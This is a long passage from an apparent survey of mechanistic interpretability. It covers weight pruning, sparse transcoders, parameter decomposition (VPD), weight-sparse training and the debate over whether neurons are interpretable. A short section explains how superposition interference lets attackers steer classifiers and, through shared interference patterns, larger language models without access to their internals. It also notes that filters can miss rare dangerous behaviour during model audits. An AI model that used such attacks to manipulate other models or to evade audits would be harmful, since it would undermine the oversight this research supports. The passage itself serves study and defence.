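The complete model has a loss of 3.38 on new text, compared with 8.32 for guessing at random among the 4,096 tokens, so removing 70% of the weights undoes about 0.2% of what the model has learned. Removing weights by size did much worse at every level. But the remaining 99 million weights are still 34 times the original transformer's parameter count, and cutting the expanded network to roughly the original's size badly hurt its performance.

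A better score would probably not change this much, because so many of the weights are helpful. In a sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, which corresponds to about 158 million in the whole network. Some of these averages are too close to zero for us to be sure they are positive, but the share of weights that were helpful by a statistically clear margin was still in the tens of percent.

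Most of these weights help very little, though. The researchers estimated that 2.43% of all weights, or about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6%, or about 45 million, account for 99%. If the 8 million weights were easy to interpret, they would describe the model much better than its original parameters do, even though they are nearly three times as numerous. But nobody has tested whether the network works with only those weights. Measuring the helpfulness of every weight was impractical, and the effect of removing many weights together may differ from the sum of their individual effects.

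### Why the features may be to blame

The researchers think the main problem is the choice of basis, meaning the set of tokens and features that the weights connect. They suggest that the model may follow simple rules about groups of tokens, such as "a token that ends a word leads to one that begins a new word". Suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word and 1,000 can begin one. The rule takes a million virtual weights if it is written token by token, and all of them are helpful, so no filter should remove any. With one feature for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", the same rule takes 2,001 weights: 1,000 into the first feature, one between the two features, and 1,000 out of the second.

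This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it by finding a better basis. Other shortcomings may contribute. Several of the transcoder's features are polysemantic, and the four attention heads probably are too. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so a fully trained model might have a different share of helpful weights.

The measurements do not scale well. Effectiveness takes little compute to measure for weights that feed the logits directly, but in a deep network most weights feed other features, and their effect on the output passes through many more layers. Helpfulness takes a lot of compute to measure even in this tiny model. For larger models, the researchers recommend developing substitutes such as ERA and TWERA, which gave results quite similar to effectiveness in their comparisons. They don't expect much from refining the score and think finding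 a better basis matters more.

### Training features to have few connections

Instead of filtering the connections afterwards, one can train the features so that few connections are enough. Drori (2025), in *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, tried this on Pythia-70M, using cross-layer transcoders for the MLP layers and sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs. Each virtual weight V has a mask M that is either 0 or 1, and each feature computes

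activation = σ(Σ M · V · (activation of the earlier feature))

where σ is the activation function. Training adjusts the masks together with the features and penalises the number of ones. The masks are the same for every input, so the result is a sparse set of global connections. Training also runs the transcoders in the ordinary way on the network's real activations and penalises differences between the two versions. This should discourage the sparse version from inventing a mechanism of its own. Negative weights can survive the masking, so the method does not rule out inhibition as ERA and TWERA do.

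The early results were ambiguous. Reconstruction improved with more connections but remained poor, partly because many features were never active. Ordinary transcoders trained the same way had much the same problem. In the run Drori examined most closely, features had a median of about 100 incoming connections. One feature, for capitalised words after "of", had 169. Many features and connections seemed interpretable, but Drori doubted that they gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary autoencoders, and expected clear gains only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature.

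Feature splitting may cause some of the excess connections, because a later feature for animals then needs a separate connection from each feature for elephants, lizards or cats. The word endings posed the same difficulty, and penalising connections did not remove it. Memory use is another obstacle because it grows with the square of the number of features. Drori suggests choosing about 1,000 candidate connections per feature according to how often features are active together, but that could exclude inhibitory connections from the start.

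Such methods are also hard to compare. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for the sparsity of connections between autoencoder features, points out that adding inactive features lowers the share of connections in use, while counting connections favours small, densely connected dictionaries. It also proposes autoencoders that reuse features from earlier layers, so a signal that only passes through a layer does not need a new feature there. In these autoencoders, 55% to 75% of a layer's active features came from earlier layers.

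All these methods filter or retrain a replacement for the network. A separate approach is to train the network itself to have few weights, which has its own faithfulness problems.

### Is it safe to ignore interference weights?

Even with a perfect filter, someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour would have to decide whether the discarded weights matter. The main reason to ignore them is that training strengthens weights that lower the loss, so any strategy a model has learned should be in its real weights. The tiny transformer gives this some support, since in the sample of 7,765 weights, the total harm from harmful weights was only about 8% of the total benefit from helpful ones. This fits the tentative view of Olah and colleagues that alignment research can concentrate on the real weights.

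Attacks are the clearest exception. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small linear networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, after compressing the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes. They proved that the most efficient way to push such a network from class j towards class k is to change each input i in proportion to

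wᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

where the vectors w are the class directions. Attacks found by a standard search closely matched this formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97.

The pentagon network shows why this matters for filtering. Let feature 1 again be French, feature 2 legal contracts and feature 3 cooking. Leaving aside the biases and ReLUs, the formula for pushing the reading from French towards contracts gives changes to the five inputs in the proportions

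−0.69, +0.69, +1.12, 0, −1.12

The two largest changes are to cooking and the unrelated fifth feature. A description that kept only the five real weights would predict that changing those two inputs doesn't affect French or contracts, so it would miss the most efficient attack.

Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary, so removing it would not stop every attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* adds indirect evidence from ResNet18. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately in versions trained to resist attacks, which would make sense if those versions had less superposition.

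An attacker may not need access to the model. In Stevinson's small networks, the share of attacks that also worked on another model rose from 5% to 98% as the two models' feature directions became more alike. Gong et al. (2026), in *Signal in the Noise*, derived interventions from interference patterns that two small language models shared, and used them to change the behaviour of larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, without access to their internals. This suggests that interference is not just random noise, although much of it varied from one training run to the next in the toy networks.

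Rare behaviour is a problem even without an attacker. Effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over a body of text, so they depend on which situations the text contains. A connection that matters on one token in ten billion would probably have no effect in the 537 million tokens the researchers used to measure effectiveness. It would score close to zero, and a filter would discard it along with the interference.

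## Can weights be split, or trained, so that each part does one job?

Scores such as TWERA can't make up for learned features that fit the network badly. Two other approaches start from the weights. Parameter decomposition splits a finished network's weights into parts and identifies which parts the network needs for each input. In weight-sparse training, a new network learns to use very few weights, so there is less to untangle.

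### Splitting the pentagon network

The obvious way to split the pentagon network is to write each of its two matrices as a sum of five parts, one per feature. Each part of the first matrix, W, reads one input and writes along that feature's direction. Each part of the second matrix, Wᵀ, reads along one feature's direction and writes to the matching output.

Suppose French is the only active feature. Four parts of the first matrix then receive zero as input. Four parts of the second matrix pick up only interference, which the bias and the ReLU remove. Only two of the ten parts affect the output, so we could remove any of the other eight, completely or partly, without changing it.

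Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for splits like this in trained networks. They set four requirements:

1. The parts add up to the network's weights.
2. Each input needs as few parts as possible.
3. On each input, the needed parts produce the network's output no matter which of the other parts are also present.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

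A part can do the same job for several features. In the earlier example, where one stored weight doubles two features, the best split is a single part that doubles whatever it receives. Two parts with half the weight each would also add up to the original weight, but every input would need both parts.

Any combination of the parts is a set of weights that the original architecture could have, whereas a transcoder can compute things the original layer can't.

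### From whole-network parts to adversarial tests

Braun and colleagues introduced the idea in early 2025 as attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed. Each part could span the whole network, so storing a hundred parts took a hundred times the network's memory. Later in 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which replaced these parts with much smaller pieces of single matrices and tested which pieces the network needed for a given input by removing others at random.

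Both methods were tested mainly on toy networks, including the one with 50 neurons and 100 inputs that Bhagat's group later re-examined. Parameter decomposition splits that network's first matrix into 100 parts, one for each input. Given Bhagat's results, this split doesn't show that the network computes 100 separate functions.

The third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), appeared in May 2026 and was the first to decompose a whole language model. It writes each weight matrix as

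W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent, which reads along the direction V and writes along the direction U. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, just as the pentagon's W has two rows but five parts. The remainder Δ is what the subcomponents leave out. Subcomponents from several matrices can be grouped into a larger parameter component, but the researchers found that most could be interpreted on their own and rarely grouped them.

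Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the original network on some text. A second network reads its activations and gives every subcomponent a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, at each token.
2. Choose a mask between g and 1 for each subcomponent. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays whole, while one with g = 0 can get any mask from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the subcomponents by their masks, run the network again and compare its predictions with the original ones.
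4. Adjust the subcomponents and the second network to lower the total loss.

Some of the masks in step 2 are random. An adversary chooses the others, using gradient ascent to find the permitted masks that change the predictions most. The total loss has five terms:

| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under the adversary's masks |
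| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents and tokens, with p above 0 |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that many tokens need |
| Delta | The size of Δ |

The frequency penalty is needed because a rank-one matrix can still do two jobs. If one mechanism responds to semicolons, another responds to Chinese text, and both write in the same direction, a single subcomponent could do the work of both. The penalty grows slightly faster than the frequency, so one subcomponent needed on 2% of tokens adds more to the penalty than two subcomponents each needed on 1%. Bushnaq's group doubt that this is the best measure of simplicity and say the field lacks a general one.

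### Why every combination has to work

Suppose three parts contribute 5, −5 and 1 to an output of 1. Removing the first two together leaves the output at 1, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once would accept the third as the whole explanation. But removing only the first changes the output to −4. VPD therefore has to treat the first two as needed too.

The stricter test also prevents memorisation. Without it, a decomposition could contain a separate part for each training text, built to give the right output for that text, with only that part marked as needed. It would then reproduce the network's output perfectly when all the other parts were removed. The stricter test's random masks would switch many of those parts back on and ruin the output. This should also make the decomposition less likely to split one general mechanism into many narrow ones, as transcoders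 often do.

If the test holds, explanations of single prompts can be combined. If one prompt needs the parts in set A and another needs those in set B, the two sets together should handle both prompts, because each set works no matter which other parts are present. In principle, one could build a global circuit this way, prompt by prompt.

Superposition limits how robust a decomposition can be to removing the parts of the weights that an input doesn't use. An adversary can keep only the unused parts whose interference has the same sign, so that small errors add up instead of cancelling, as they do with the worst combinations of active features. Requiring complete robustness could therefore rule out a good decomposition, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough.

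### A language model in about 10,000 parts

VPD was applied to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. It could split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into as many as 38,912 subcomponents, but it used only 9,972. Processing a token requires 205 of them on average.

They measured the loss with different sets of subcomponents left in. They also calculated how much of the original training run it would take to reach the same loss:

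| What remains | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the needed subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as it did 10% of the way through training. That is a large loss, although this measure makes losses look large because the last small improvements in a model take most of the compute. The only comparable figure the researchers found was also 10%, for an autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4.

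The decomposition does less well on robustness. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts can therefore severely distort the output, though the researchers think a better decomposition could be much more robust.

When researchers replaced all four MLP layers, VPD did less damage than transcoders for a given number of active parts, however they counted the parts. But they had trained VPD to match the model's output and the transcoders to match each layer. When they trained both on the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although it still did better on an objective other than the one used in training. In a test where a language model judged which texts belonged together, VPD's subcomponents were about as coherent as the features of ordinary transcoders,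 provided that importances below 0.1 counted as zero.

VPD was less prone to splitting than transcoders. The number of subcomponents it used hardly changed when the number available ranged from half to four times the original, while larger transcoders kept producing more features.

The parts that a decomposition finds still depend partly on the random seed. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that in two decompositions of this model with different seeds, the best-matching subcomponents had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5. Some of the differences may be harmless, but the parts of a network are clearly not yet as well defined as they are in the pentagon.

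### Attention that spans several heads

Transcoders replace only MLP layers, but VPD can split attention matrices in the same way as any others. If Q and K are sums of subcomponents, a head's score between two tokens is a sum over pairs, one from each matrix. Leaving out the effect of distance between the tokens, each pair contributes

(V_Q · xᵢ) × (U_Q · U_K) × (V_K · xⱼ)

The two outer factors measure how strongly each subcomponent responds to its token. The middle factor depends only on the weights and can differ between heads, because one subcomponent can cover all the heads in a layer.

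In the model's second layer, one pair of subcomponents, both active on more than 96% of tokens, is responsible for much of the attention to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had a moderate or strong amount of it. The usual approach would describe one particular head as the "previous token head", because it puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. The heads seem to share this way of choosing tokens but copy different information from them, although the evidence that they copy different information is weak.

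Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually matters only if "it", "there" or "here" came before, because those words activate the matching key subcomponents. Together, they detect phrases such as "it is", but not very precisely, because a verb late in a text sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Six parts or 150?

The researchers also built attribution graphs with subcomponents as nodes. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The graph for this prediction has 150 subcomponents, and two paths contribute most:

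- Subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to "princess". Attention in the last layer then carries a signal about women to the token "lost". Removing one subcomponent at the end of this path changes the model's top prediction to "his".
- Subcomponents that respond to the verb "lost" feed others in the third MLP layer, which favour pronouns.

A simpler search, without random or adversarial masks, finds a graph with only six subcomponents, which closely match these two paths. Those six alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does, and they even work on "The lady lost". These results alone don't show that the other 144 are unnecessary.

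When the adversary can restore any of the discarded subcomponents, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005 for the small graph, compared with 0.443 for the large one. The six subcomponents can produce the answer, but they don't suppress other paths that would produce different answers, as the complete model must.

A test on bracket matching shows more clearly how the pruned graph can mislead. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant attention outputs in the second layer of the full model cuts this to 0.015. Removing them from the pruned graph, with everything outside it switched off, leaves the probability at almost 1, which wrongly suggests that the second layer's attention doesn't matter.

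Even the large graph is incomplete. Its edges come from gradients on one prompt, so they measure how strongly one subcomponent influences another but don't give the function that connects them. The graph alone is therefore not enough to calculate the model's output.

### Editing one part, and reaching larger models

If a subcomponent does one job, changing its write direction should change that job and little else. Bushnaq's team chose one that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They pointed its write direction towards the token "o" to make the model turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects.

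The researchers compared the manual edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on ten examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit on nearby text but larger ones elsewhere. With 947 examples, LoRA had smaller side effects on both. The researchers had also picked the task because emoticons seemed to have their own subcomponents, so the result is only a modest demonstration.

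Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a harder test on a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. To save compute, they decomposed only what the model needs for chosen texts and left everything else in Δ. For the Python lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", they found 248 subcomponents. They then took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one subcomponent specific to each line, and swapped the write directions within each pair. After the swaps, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. Training had not optimised for such swaps, so their success is better evidence than a good reconstruction. This is still an easy case, because the model had memorised two short phrases.

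Vigouroux and Sharkey also applied the targeted method to CSS, a language for styling web pages, in the four-layer model. It used about 7% of the compute of the complete decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model built from these alone predicted CSS roughly as the original did but failed on every other language they tried. But when several mechanisms can do the same job, the method may keep one and leave the others hidden in Δ.

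In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split the weights of a much larger model, Qwen-3-8B. Their method ties each part of the weights to features that it reads or writes and checks the reconstruction at the weight matrix itself, which gives training a more direct signal. This also narrows the choice among the many possible splits. But the parts then depend on how well the method has found the features, a dependence that VPD was meant to avoid.

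### Training with almost every weight at zero

Decomposition starts with a trained network and tries to untangle its weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent the tangle during training. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

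A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Spreading one signal over many coordinates would use up scarce weights, so training should favor giving each signal its own coordinates.

To find circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The nodes were neurons, single channels of attention heads, and single coordinates that a layer reads or writes, and the edges were the nonzero weights between them. The team gave every node a switch and used gradient descent to search for the fewest nodes that kept the task loss at 0.15, freezing the discarded nodes at their average activations. The same nodes had to work on every prompt and token, so each circuit covers a whole task.

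The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges:

1. In an early MLP layer, one neuron's output is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another's is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second signal as its value. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value favours a single one.

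No part of this description stands for a whole layer or an unexplained vector. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar overall loss. Keeping only the circuit preserved task performance, and removing only the circuit severely damaged it.

The best evidence came from a task where the model must close a nested list with two brackets and a flat list with one. The circuit measures nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the complete model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They could also make it mistake a flat list for a nested one by putting a stray bracket in a comment before the list.

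Such circuits would be harder to interpret without a task in mind. The main components of the string circuit have 41 edges, of which the task uses nine. A simplified account of the bracket circuit includes four edges, but 283 connect its channels to the rest of the network.

### The price of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply large solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. With a fixed number of nonzero weights, a wider model was more capable and easier to interpret. But the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and on harder tasks some concepts were still spread over several nodes. The team doesn't expect sparse models to match the best dense ones.

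Making a trained model sparse doesn't seem to simplify its circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from trained image transformers and then searched for circuits. The original model's circuits included 7.3% of its attention heads and MLP units, and the pruned models' circuits included slightly more. The models and tasks differ from OpenAI's, but the result suggests that a network has to be sparse during training to benefit from sparsity.

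Gao's team also connected a sparse model to a dense one by training "bridges" at every layer to translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second example worked less well. Sparse models could eventually help explain dense ones this way, but a sparse model used like this would be another replacement model, and researchers would have to check that it uses the same steps as the dense model.

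Others have begun to study the sparse models that OpenAI released. In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) looked for units that respond to 106 Python constructs and built-in names. To check whether units responded to a construct or only to its keyword, Wilam also showed the model the keyword in comments, strings and longer words. Among the most strongly active units in one layer, 10 of the 16 units for simple statements such as "break" and "import" responded to the statement but not to the bare word. None of the 36 units for built-in names such as "print" did. Wilam calls these sets of units circuits, but the study didn't remove any of them or trace the connections between them, so it shows where information is present but not how the model uses it.

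### Small circuits that the model does not use

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated OpenAI's experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on most tasks, and the circuits looked easy to read. Drori then compared these circuits with the complete models and found four problems.

The search could find circuits even for a nonsensical task. Drori searched for circuits that continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and continue the same sentence about Leo with "is". Circuits with about 30 nodes did this correctly more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, where the next word is "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

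In the circuit for the sensible task, a head attended equally to every token, although it attended strongly to the name in the complete model. The circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that were nearly inactive on other words. It therefore left out the step by which the model finds the name.

Some nodes also changed their meaning. One detected questions in the pruned circuit, but its activation in the complete model didn't distinguish questions from other sentences.

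The last problem was that circuits could fail on new prompts. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun has to match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name worked just as well. Of 100 searches with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits used this wrong rule. Those circuits failed when both names had the same gender, although the complete model was right 81% of the time.

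Rescaling the residual stream is part of the explanation. Suppose the complete model produces a vector of length 10 with a component of 1 towards the right answer, and a pruned circuit produces a vector of length 0.6 with a component of 0.5 in that direction. Rescaling both vectors to length 1 makes the component 0.1 in the model and 0.83 in the circuit. Holding the scaling factors at their original values made the circuits much larger, but it didn't reliably fix their behaviour on new prompts.

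Drori blames the search, not sparse training. Drori's study also set discarded nodes to zero, while Gao's team set them to their averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, at about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. OpenAI's bracket circuit also predicted mistakes in the complete model, which an invented circuit would be unlikely to do. But Gao's team acknowledge that their circuits fail stricter tests. For instance, it should be possible to replace an irrelevant node's activation with any value it normally takes, but this was much harder to achieve than freezing the node at its average.

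Drori's circuits resemble the six-part graph for "princess". In both cases, a search found a small set of parts that gave the right answer when nearly everything else was switched off. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition recommended the same remedy, which is to let an adversary choose which discarded nodes to switch back on. It is not yet known whether sparse models would still have circuits 16 times smaller under such a test.

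### Where interference remains

Neither method gives every part a separate channel to the next. In the pentagon example, parameter decomposition correctly finds the ten parts, but the first five still write into the same two dimensions that the second five read, so the virtual weights between them, including the interference, are unchanged. On the French recipe, the network's output is mistaken, and the decomposition would reproduce the mistake. It would mark the part for legal contracts as needed, because removing that part changes the output.

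Causal importance helps by identifying the parts that matter on one input. In the 67-million-parameter model, the 205 subcomponents needed for an average token form about 21,000 pairs, compared with nearly 50 million for all 9,972. But causal importance is measured for parts, not for the connections between them. Two parts can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are needed on the same token for unrelated reasons. A global circuit of parameter components would therefore need a filter for connections, just as one made of learned features does.

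Sparse weights deal with this more directly. Two neurons have a nonzero virtual weight along the residual stream only if one writes to a coordinate that the other reads. If each neuron writes to four random coordinates out of 2,048 and reads from four, fewer than 1% of pairs share one, compared with nearly all pairs in a dense network. But this holds only for the sparse network, and the models people use are dense. Parameter decomposition can be applied to the dense network itself. The largest model that VPD has completely decomposed so far has 67 million parameters, although *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* was announced with the view that the approach is more or less ready for larger models.

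## Do neurons mix signals as much as was thought?

Transcoders, parameter decomposition and sparse training are all ways around the supposed problem that a network's neurons mix too many signals to be interpreted. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for this and that most neurons have one main function. If that is right, neurons could serve directly as the nodes of a trace, and researchers would not have to train a second network to find better ones.

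### The cat, the car and the dogs

Much of the original evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In their 2020 essay *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described an InceptionV1 neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also described a circuit that seemed to explain how such neurons arise, in which a car feature in one layer appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next.

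They interpret this as a kind of storage, in which the network would save neurons by representing "car" as a combination of dog neurons that later neurons read out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car adds 1 to each of four dog neurons, while a dog adds 1 to only one of them. A later neuron that sums the four receives 4 from a car and 1 from a dog, so a threshold of 2 tells them apart.

Two studies of language models in 2023 were also discouraging. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In a project Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

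A study listed by the research programme MATS looked for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons, but middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for some higher-level features.

### Nothing reads the combination

Cammarata found the car circuit with Olah in 2019 and now rejects the explanation they gave. No later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons, so the network isn't storing a car signal there. In the invented example, the four dog neurons would still respond to cars, but no neuron would sum them. Cammarata regards the spread of car responses across dog neurons as ordinary generalisation and knows of no other published circuit with the structure that the storage explanation requires.

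The cat-and-car neuron may also have a simple explanation. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

This undermines one explanation of mixed neurons, but it doesn't show that the neurons are less mixed. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible cause of it. The rotated pair of features was an example of polysemanticity without superposition.

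Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99% to 100%. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated things to share one, the small versions should have been full of arbitrary mixtures instead.

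Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures in language models to the way neurons develop during training, a process Cammarata calls "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily conclude that it detected unrelated things.

The best-known figure in the essay concerns Qwen3-32B and counts "poles" rather than neurons. Many current language models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the stream:

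activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the layer's input, g and u are two directions the neuron reads from, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Since u · x can be positive or negative, the neuron can add its write vector to the stream or subtract it. These are its two poles, and each can have its own role. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main role, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related roles, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

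The essay is informal, presents its thesis as a working hypothesis and describes these audits as preliminary. The percentages also depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Its seemingly unrelated activations often turned out to predict that "boat" comes next. The tool had missed this because it used only earlier text. Corrections like this are reasonable, but people who expect two topics to be related will often find a relation, so the 90% figure needs a test that doesn't rely on such judgements.

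The same news summary includes sharp early criticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the post little more than a hunch that left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and thought the post would give outsiders unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it did little to change the overall outlook for interpretability. Cammarata conceded that the result is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

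### Removing the weakest activations

Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's MLP layers consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For every token in every layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations among the chosen experts' 4,096 neurons and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

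That rise is small but perhaps not negligible. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq's group decomposed, a 4.8% rise was equivalent to losing 73% of the training compute, though the two models are too different for an exact comparison.

Sparse activity is also weak evidence against mixing, because superposition works best when few features are active. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's toy network, at least 86% of the neurons are inactive when one feature is active, yet every neuron serves ten or more features.

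Tigges's group studied mixing more directly by tracing which earlier neurons drive each neuron's activation in different contexts and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped these "subcircuits" into "modes". Because this method relies mainly on a neuron's place in the computation, responding to texts on two different subjects doesn't automatically count as having two jobs. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

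They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested and gave the description to a judge model, which used it in three ways:

- It predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these back into the network repaired 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
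- It wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because random text is seldom about anything close to the neuron's subject, so a vague description such as "American places" might do well. The simulation is more demanding because the description has to stand in for the neuron while the network runs, but it covers only strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues found easiest to describe.

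### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most earlier descriptions of neurons relied on the texts that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at their output instead. A neuron's write vector is fixed, so its output moves the residual stream along the same line whatever activated the neuron.

To find out what the push means, they used the J-lens, a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced at Anthropic a few months before. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains how it works: nudge the stream at one layer, record how the final layer changes, and average the response over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix J for that layer. A neuron with the write vector w then changes the token scores by roughly

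W_U J w

for each unit of activation, where W_U is the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. The tokens with the highest scores indicate what the neuron adds.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on both a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't include the name John. But its output has a single function, which is to add "John".

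Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Recall of facts was more spread out. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

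The 1% figure covers only mixtures within what a neuron adds, so a neuron that fires for several unrelated reasons can still count as unmixed, as the "John" neuron does. The lens also expresses everything as an average effect on tokens, so it could miss a signal that a later layer uses for something other than predicting a word, such as setting where the model attends.

Neurons also did reasonably well in practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons were mostly better at spotting harmful text than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

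### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers at the lab Transluce had traced circuits in neurons a year earlier. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that previous comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output. Those are coordinates of the residual stream, where nothing in the architecture favours one direction over another. Inside the layer, each activation passes through its own nonlinear step, which encourages signals to line up with single neurons. Using these activations instead made the circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

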